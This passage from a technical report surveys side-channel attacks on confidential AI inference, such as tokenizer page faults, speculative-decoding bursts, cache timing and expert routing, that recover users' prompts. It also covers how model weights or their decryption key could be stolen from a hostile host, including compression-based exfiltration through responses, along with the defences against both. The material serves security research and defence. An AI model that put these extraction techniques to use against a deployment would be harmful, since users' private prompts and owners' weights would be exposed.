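Some leakage comes from methods that make models faster. In speculative decoding, a faster process guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. More guesses are correct when the text is predictable, so its tokens arrive in larger bursts. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) describes how a network observer can use these bursts to recognize a user's query.

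Zhang and colleagues measured how much the bursts alone reveal. On their own server, which used speculative decoding to guess up to six tokens at a time, a classifier using only the number of tokens per burst identified the correct one of ten medical topics 78% of the time. On OpenAI's GPT-4o API, where they saw no sign of speculative decoding, the same method was right 11% of the time, about the same as chance.

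An inference server can save work by caching intermediate results for text that several prompts share, so it answers a repeated prompt faster. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) shows that an attacker with only an account on the service can use this timing difference to discover other users' prompts. Giving each user a separate cache would prevent this, but the server would have to recompute results that users could otherwise share.

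How these two methods behave inside confidential VMs is less clear. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a May 2026 survey, found no systematic study of leakage through speculative decoding or the model's main cache in such VMs.

### Prompts recovered from page faults

Information about a prompt also leaks before the model runs. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks each one up in a table, so which parts of the table it reads depends on the prompt. The table is in private memory, but the host can block a page and learn when the guest next tries to access it. The host can also time its own memory accesses to learn which parts of a page are in the processor's cache.

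In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) combined these signals on TDX. They first spent about six hours finding where the guest kept the table, which required sending the guest prompts of their own. They could then recover each user's prompt from a single run.

- For 500 short questions, the recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original with Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar with Google's Gemma 3. More than half of the prompts came out perfectly.
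- For 500 invented customer profiles, they recovered complete credit card details in 79% of cases with Llama and 94% with Gemma.

The guests had one virtual processor and ran small models with llama.cpp, so a busy server might be harder to follow. But moving the model to a confidential GPU would not help, because the tokenizer normally stays on the main processor. Nor would keeping the weights secret if the model uses a publicly known vocabulary, as most do.

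Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) found a different leak in *SparSEEty*, in programs that save time by skipping neurons a token does not activate. In most of the models they tested, one neuron's weights fill two pages, so page faults reveal which neurons the program used. The host located those pages partly from the guest's disk reads, since each request to a virtual disk specifies which sectors to read. Ordinary disk encryption does not prevent this because it leaves the data in the same order.

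Jo and colleagues recovered both prompts and responses almost completely from all five models they tested by watching 100 neurons in each model's first layer. The monitoring slowed the models by only 3.7% to 7.2%. The attacker needed a copy of the base model but did not have to query the service. The attack works only if the inference program skips neurons and runs at least partly on the CPU. The researchers added the skipping themselves for two of the models. When only the less active half of the neurons ran on the CPU, recovery remained perfect for three models but almost failed for one.

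### Transfers to a confidential GPU

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts data in transit between the guest and the GPU. Without trusted I/O, the encrypted data passes through a bounce buffer, where the host can observe it.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examined this traffic on an H100 GPU. The contents of commands were encrypted, but the command queue headers were not, so the host could see when the driver issued a command and when the GPU had handled it. On one path, transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. The researchers did not recover any prompts this way. They also could not analyse NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, which handles the transfer of user data and model weights.

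Sharing a GPU creates further leaks. *PAGE404* (2026) reports that a tenant on one partition of a GPU could estimate how many tokens a language model on another partition had processed, with an average error of 4.6. If a guest has a whole GPU to itself, there is no tenant on another partition to make this estimate.

### What leaks about the model

The host can estimate a model's size from how much data the guest reads from disk at startup. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, or 8 GB at one byte. Network observers can also learn something about the model, because tokenizers divide words differently. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek splits "severability" into pieces of 5 and 7 letters, while GPT splits it into pieces of 2, 3 and 7. Neither kind of observation reveals the model's weights.

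Expert routing reveals more about the prompt than about the model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few specialized parts of its network, called experts, and the choice depends on the token. According to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), someone who knows these choices can recover most of the text. The paper does not explain how an attacker would observe these choices.

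*MoEcho* (2025) used traces that expert routing leaves in hardware to infer prompts and reconstruct responses on four open-source models. *GATEBLEED* (2025) identified the chosen expert every time, but in a small model with two experts, one of which had at least eight more layers than the other. Experts of equal size would be harder to tell apart.

### Padding, batching and relays

The simplest defence against token-length leakage is to add filler to each message. In the example above, padding every token to 16 characters would make all four messages 118 bytes long. Since an average token has about 4.5 characters, this would increase traffic by only about 11%. Padding would not hide the number of tokens or when they arrive, and tokens longer than 16 characters would need extra messages.

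Providers have mostly chosen padding of random length, which is easier to add but hides less. McDonald and Bar Or measured how this padding and two alternatives affected their topic classifier. They report the results for GPT-4o mini, which was highly vulnerable and unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Classifier's score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% → 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
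| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Adding dummy messages | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested. They judged that random padding probably makes the attack impractical for now, even though the score remains high.

A stronger defence is to send messages of equal size at a fixed rate, with dummy messages whenever the model has nothing ready. This hides bursts as well as lengths. McDonald and Bar Or did not test it and warn that it would add considerable bandwidth use and delay. The host could still tell roughly how long the answer was from when the stream ended, unless the service kept sending dummy messages after the answer was complete.

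A relay protects the user's identity instead. The user connects through a server run by another company, which knows the user's address but cannot decrypt the request. The host sees only the relay's address. It can still guess the topic from the traffic, but it can't tell whose conversation it is unless the user logs in under their own name or identifies themselves in the prompt. If the relay and the host work together, they can match messages by size and time.

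Cloudflare added random padding after Weiss and colleagues published their work, and OpenAI and Microsoft did so after Whisper Leak. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's chatbots combined batching with padding. However, many smaller companies build their own chatbots on these providers' APIs, and common software for such chatbots sends text to users one token at a time, without padding. The provider's defence then protects only the connection between the provider and the smaller company. A company that runs a model in a confidential VM has to check the connection that reaches its users.

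### Hiding the tokenizer's lookups

Padding messages does not hide page faults. To hide those, the tokenizer has to read memory in a pattern that does not depend on the prompt. Oblivious RAM does this by shuffling the stored data and adding dummy reads, so that any two equally long sequences of lookups look alike.

Hornetz and colleagues found that an oblivious table made each lookup 53 to 369 times slower. They considered this acceptable because a lookup still took only microseconds, far less than the model needs to answer a short prompt. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) disagreed after measuring the whole service. With a standard oblivious design they had tuned, tokenizing took 19.3 times as long, and users waited on average 3.1 times as long for the first token.

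Lee and colleagues removed most of that delay. The tokenizer's tables never change, so their system can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle one while the others are in use. It also tokenizes the next part of a long prompt while the GPU is processing the previous part. At prompt lengths typical of real services, three of the four models they tested on a TDX guest with an H100 GPU then produced the first token as quickly as without protection. The extra copies take up memory. The host can still see how long the prompt is, though a service can obscure this by rounding prompt lengths up to a few standard sizes.

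Jo and colleagues suggest defending against their attack by turning off neuron skipping, but this can reduce the model's speed by up to half. Shuffling the weights within an encrypted model file has less overhead, but an attacker who can send prompts to the service could still learn the new arrangement.

### Whether confidential computing promises to prevent this

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) calls the signals "architecturally permitted observation" and says that guest software can prevent the attack by following Intel's side-channel guidelines. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) places the same techniques outside SEV-SNP's threat model and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. The attack was specific to Intel processors. Hornetz and colleagues did not test AMD's or Arm's, though others have shown cache attacks on AMD's SEV.

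Hornetz and colleagues accept that the exclusion is Intel's stated policy, but object that it leaves the problem to application developers, who lack practical tools even to measure it. They would also like hardware changes. If the processor's caches distinguished between data encrypted with different keys, two of the four signals they used would disappear.

The hardware does keep the contents of private memory secret, so the chip makers' position is consistent, but their advice is hard to follow. A tokenizer consists largely of the memory accesses that developers are told to avoid, and making one oblivious at an acceptable speed was a research project in 2026. Intel also hasn't left side channels entirely to the customer, since TDX includes countermeasures against single-stepping and keeps the host from editing the guest's page tables directly.

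A company that tells users its cloud operator cannot see their prompts is promising more than Intel or AMD does, so it has to provide the extra protection itself. Hornetz and colleagues informed Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI of their findings in November 2025, because all six publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI services. If the company publishes the guest's code, a user could check for an oblivious tokenizer through the launch measurement. Padding is easier to verify, since anyone can record their own connection and check the message sizes.

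## What a clean measurement leaves open for model weights

The attacks on inference traffic recovered prompts and answers but not the model's weights. Theft of the weights would be harder to undo, because a thief can run a copy without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. According to RAND (2024), a US research organization, the thief would otherwise need only enough computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal. A confidential VM can help keep weights from whoever operates the server, but the launch measurement covers only part of what that protection requires.

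### From storage to the GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model on servers whose operator the model's owner does not trust. Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. In a confidential VM with a GPU, the weights take roughly the following path.

The owner encrypts the weights and uploads the file to cloud storage, where the host can copy, delete or withhold it. If the host substitutes a file the owner never encrypted, the guest can detect this with authenticated encryption. The measurement doesn't cover other copies of the weights, such as an unencrypted backup left over from training.

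To decrypt the file, the guest then requests the data key from a key service, sending an attestation report and a public key, much as a Nitro Enclave does with AWS KMS. The measurement matters most at this step because the owner can use it to identify the program requesting the key. The host still controls when guests start, how many there are and whether their requests arrive.

The guest reads the encrypted weights through a virtual disk or network card and decrypts them in private memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so that everyone involved can inspect its source code. The measurement identifies the loader and the kernel but does not show that they are free of bugs. The host supplies the guest's devices and interrupts, so it can try to exploit a driver bug or send a false exception while the decryption key is in memory.

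The guest then sends the weights to the GPU. Without trusted I/O, it encrypts them again with a session key shared with the GPU and passes them through a bounce buffer. The guest's launch measurement does not cover the GPU, so the guest must check a separate report from the GPU before sending anything. The host chooses which GPU to attach and sees the size and timing of each transfer. It can also record the traffic, which gives it a second encrypted copy of the weights. In another design, only the GPU can obtain the data key, and software on the CPU forwards an encrypted file that it cannot read.

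Once the model is serving users, the guest should send out only the model's answers. The measurement shows that the owner approved the serving code, but the owner still has to judge whether that code could leak anything else. The host carries every message and can restart the guest at any time. Each restart makes the guest fetch the key and load the weights again, which gives a hostile host another chance to attack the loading step.

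### One terabyte and 32 bytes

Weights differ from most secrets in being very large. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB. At an outgoing rate of 1 MB per second, copying it takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

A limit on outgoing data gives the owner time to notice a theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. The paper adds that text is easier to compress than weights, so an owner who compresses the model's answers can set a stricter limit without cutting users off.

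Attackers can use compression too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, considered an attacker who has reached the unencrypted weights and smuggles them out inside the model's responses to fake accounts. The attacker can steal a compressed copy that is unusable at first and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it on one billion tokens. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 1.6%.

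At 1.15 bits per parameter, the 1 TB model would shrink to about 144 GB. Nobody has shown that a model of that size would still work after this much compression. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, but they based their most extreme estimate, 160-fold compression of a 70-billion-parameter model, on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals rather than on a test of the restored model.

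The table compares three limits. The two stricter ones are examples from RAND, which suggests 1% of the weights' size per year for researchers who run their own code on the weights, and 5% across all connections at a higher security level.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights (1 TB) | Compressed weights (144 GB) | Key (32 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 40 hours | 0.03 milliseconds |
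| 5% of the weights' size per year (1.6 KB per second) | 20 years | 2.9 years | 20 milliseconds |
| 1% of the weights' size per year (317 bytes per second) | 100 years | 14 years | 0.1 seconds |

The host already has the encrypted model file, so it only needs to steal the 32-byte key to get the whole model. Even a leak as slow as WeSee's is fast enough for that.

The guest can reduce this risk by erasing the data key as soon as it has loaded the weights. An attacker who compromises the guest later must then copy the weights directly or find the GPU's session key, which decrypts any traffic the host recorded. But a host that attacks the guest during loading, or forces a restart, can still try to steal the data key.

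Limits on outgoing data help if they also cover the encrypted file. If every copy of that file is in a building where hardware limits outgoing data, a thief with the key still has to get 1 TB out. The owner then can't keep the encrypted weights somewhere less secure, such as ordinary cloud storage, which encryption would otherwise make possible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow such storage but warn that a thief could keep a copy of the encrypted file until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. On a rented cloud, the provider holds the file and runs the network, so a limit that the provider enforces does not restrain the provider itself.

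### Conditions for releasing the key

The owner's best opportunity to check more than the measurement is just before releasing the key. A key service can refuse a guest whose measurement is correct if other conditions are not met.

| Condition | What the key service checks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware versions | Whether the platform has the manufacturer's published fixes | Attacks for which no fix exists yet |
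| Policy bits | Whether the guest forbids debugging and migration, for example | Attacks that change the policy after the check |
| Instance count | Its own list of the guests it has admitted | A guest that seems to have crashed but is still running beside its replacement |
| Short-lived keys | Whether the key or the permission to fetch it has expired | Use of an old key on an old copy of the file |
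| Known location | Whether the chip's identifier is on a list of approved servers | A false list, or a server that someone has moved |

Short-lived keys help less with weights than with most secrets. If a master key encrypts the data key, replacing the master key is quick but leaves the data key unchanged. To replace the data key, the owner has to re-encrypt all 1 TB of weights, and the host may have kept the old file, which the old key still decrypts. A short-lived permission is more useful, because someone who steals it can't use it for long.

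Extra copies of the guest don't by themselves reveal the weights, since each copy runs the approved code, but they give the host more targets to attack. They could also let the host offer the model to its own customers, unless the guest checks who is using it.

A chip identifier shows which processor signed the report but not where it is, so the owner depends on the provider's records for the location. The network connection doesn't prove location either. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection and that none stopped an attacker from relaying the evidence.

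The owner also has to withdraw approval from old guests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start a retired guest with a known flaw, use its still-accepted measurement to obtain the key, and then exploit the flaw. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a guest needs to load the weights. They also recommend logging every decryption, which would reveal a host that keeps restarting guests.

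Where the key service runs matters as much as what it checks. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but the provider could bypass its rules, and an intruder who takes over the owner's cloud account could edit them. A service on the owner's machine avoids both problems, but the owner has to build it securely and verify attestation reports correctly. The service can also run inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. This is difficult if the environment has no lasting storage, because a restart would erase the key.

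Even a well-placed key service checks the guest only when the guest requests the key. It cannot detect whether the host later exploits a bug or watches the guest's page faults. Asking the guest for a new report every hour would reveal some changes, such as a move to another chip, but not a break-in, because the launch measurement stays the same after an attacker takes over the kernel.

### How RAND, laboratories and standards treat the host

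RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels for model weights, from SL1 to SL5. From SL4 upwards, which is meant to withstand state-backed attackers, it no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It recommends confidential computing at SL4, on three conditions:

- The protected environment resists physical attacks.
- It generates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key never leaves it.
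- It runs only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's responses.

SEV-SNP alone does not meet the first condition, because AMD excludes invasive physical attacks from its threat model. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, but RAND described the technology as "not production-ready" in mid-2024. The experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

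The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) reported that developers were already using confidential computing to protect frontier-scale models. But the consortium exists to promote the technology, so its report is weak evidence of how well those systems would withstand a hostile host.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls every machine, network and storage system outside the protected environment, which is close to AMD's view of the hypervisor. They treat flaws in the processor, hypervisor or GPU as risks inherent in the technology, to be managed by watching for disclosures and patching promptly. On a rented server, the owner of the weights cannot install a firmware patch, but can refuse to release keys until the provider has installed it.

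The ASL-3 security measures Anthropic announced in May 2025 had a narrower aim, to protect weights from non-state attackers. They include two-person approval for sensitive actions and limits on outgoing data. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that these limits turn the size of the weights into an advantage, and that Anthropic expected to lower the limits until a thief would struggle to get the weights out before being detected. This is a sound defence against an intruder who has to send the weights through Anthropic's network, but it does not address a host that already holds an encrypted copy elsewhere and needs only the key.

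The strictest proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government specialists. It requires GPUs and other AI chips to protect weights even when the host is compromised. The chip keeps its keys in a component that the host cannot reach. It must block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt its output before restoring that access.

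Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a protected environment on the CPU, so a successful attack on SEV-SNP or TDX could also endanger weights on the GPU. They also warn that a compromised host might combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal. One possible defence is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not trust the CPU.

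The draft also calls for hardware limits on outgoing data but does not set exact thresholds. Such limits work only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the laboratory needs. They do little to protect smaller secrets, such as the research ideas behind a model, which RAND (2026) covers in a follow-up report.

Official standards were still in progress in mid-2026. In May, NIST released a draft on confidential computing in the cloud, announced in *Hardware-Enabled Security* (NIST, 2026). The draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) followed in July. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 draft.

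### Own servers and rented servers

A laboratory with its own servers can measure the host as well as the guest. It builds the host's kernel and device emulation itself, so it knows which hashes to expect, and it can delay an update until it has recorded the new ones. RAND recommends a similar check at SL3, in which the security team keeps a read-only master copy of security-critical software and frequently compares the running systems with it. A cloud customer would need the provider's cooperation to measure the host this way.

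The laboratory can also keep other organizations off its machines, which RAND requires at SL3 too. This would have stopped outside tenants from attacking it through the KVM escapes of 2026. Cloud customers can get much the same benefit by renting whole servers.

Hardware limits on outgoing data are harder to obtain in a rented cloud. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet its SL4 storage requirements, though a more specialized service might. The stricter SL5 draft cuts the laboratory's network off from the outside. Systems with direct access to the weights must stay within a single facility, and any transfer too large for the outgoing limit must travel on encrypted physical media. These rules suit a laboratory that uses its best models internally for research, but not one that serves them to the public.

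A laboratory that owns its servers still can't assume the host is trustworthy, because an intruder or a dishonest employee with root access has the same powers as a hostile cloud operator and may find it easier to reach the hardware. A confidential VM protects the weights from such an attacker only if somebody else controls the key service. Otherwise, the attacker could approve a malicious guest and have the service send it the key. Renting cloud servers makes this separation easier, provided the laboratory runs the key service outside the provider's control.

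Using several clouds adds further risk. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so they are only as safe as the least protected site. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) notes that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing.

### What a clean measurement guarantees

The table assumes a guest with a clean measurement and a key service that checks the whole attestation report. It also assumes the report is genuine, which is uncertain if someone has extracted the chip's signing seed or used an interconnect attack such as Fabricked.

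| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The guest started with the approved firmware, kernel and loader | Established | The launch measurement covers them in a direct boot |
| The guest's policy forbade debugging at launch | Established | The report contains the policy |
| The public key in the request came from this guest | Established | The guest put the key or its hash in the report |
| The host cannot read the data key or the weights in private memory | Only if the guest and hardware have no flaw | Driver bugs, false exceptions and processor flaws such as Skyfall can expose them |
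| The approved code is still running unchanged | Only if the guest and hardware have no flaw | The launch measurement does not change after a break-in |
| Debugging stays off | Only if the hardware has no flaw | Attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX have turned it on after launch |
| The weights reach only a genuine, protected GPU | Only if the guest and GPU have no flaw | The guest has to check the GPU's own report |
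| Only the model's answers leave the guest | Only if the guest has no flaw | The measurement identifies the code but does not show that it is correct |
| The host runs patched software | Not established | The report does not cover the hypervisor, host kernel or device emulation |
| Nobody has copied the encrypted weights | Not established | The host controls the storage |
| No unencrypted copy exists elsewhere | Not established | The measurement covers one guest |
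| This is the latest and only copy of the guest | Not established | Every copy has the same measurement, and preventing rollback takes a record outside the host |
| The server is in an approved location | Not established | The chip's identifier does not show where it is |
| The host learns nothing about users' prompts | Not established | It sees message sizes, timing and page faults |
| The model stays available | Not established | The host can stop the guest at any time |
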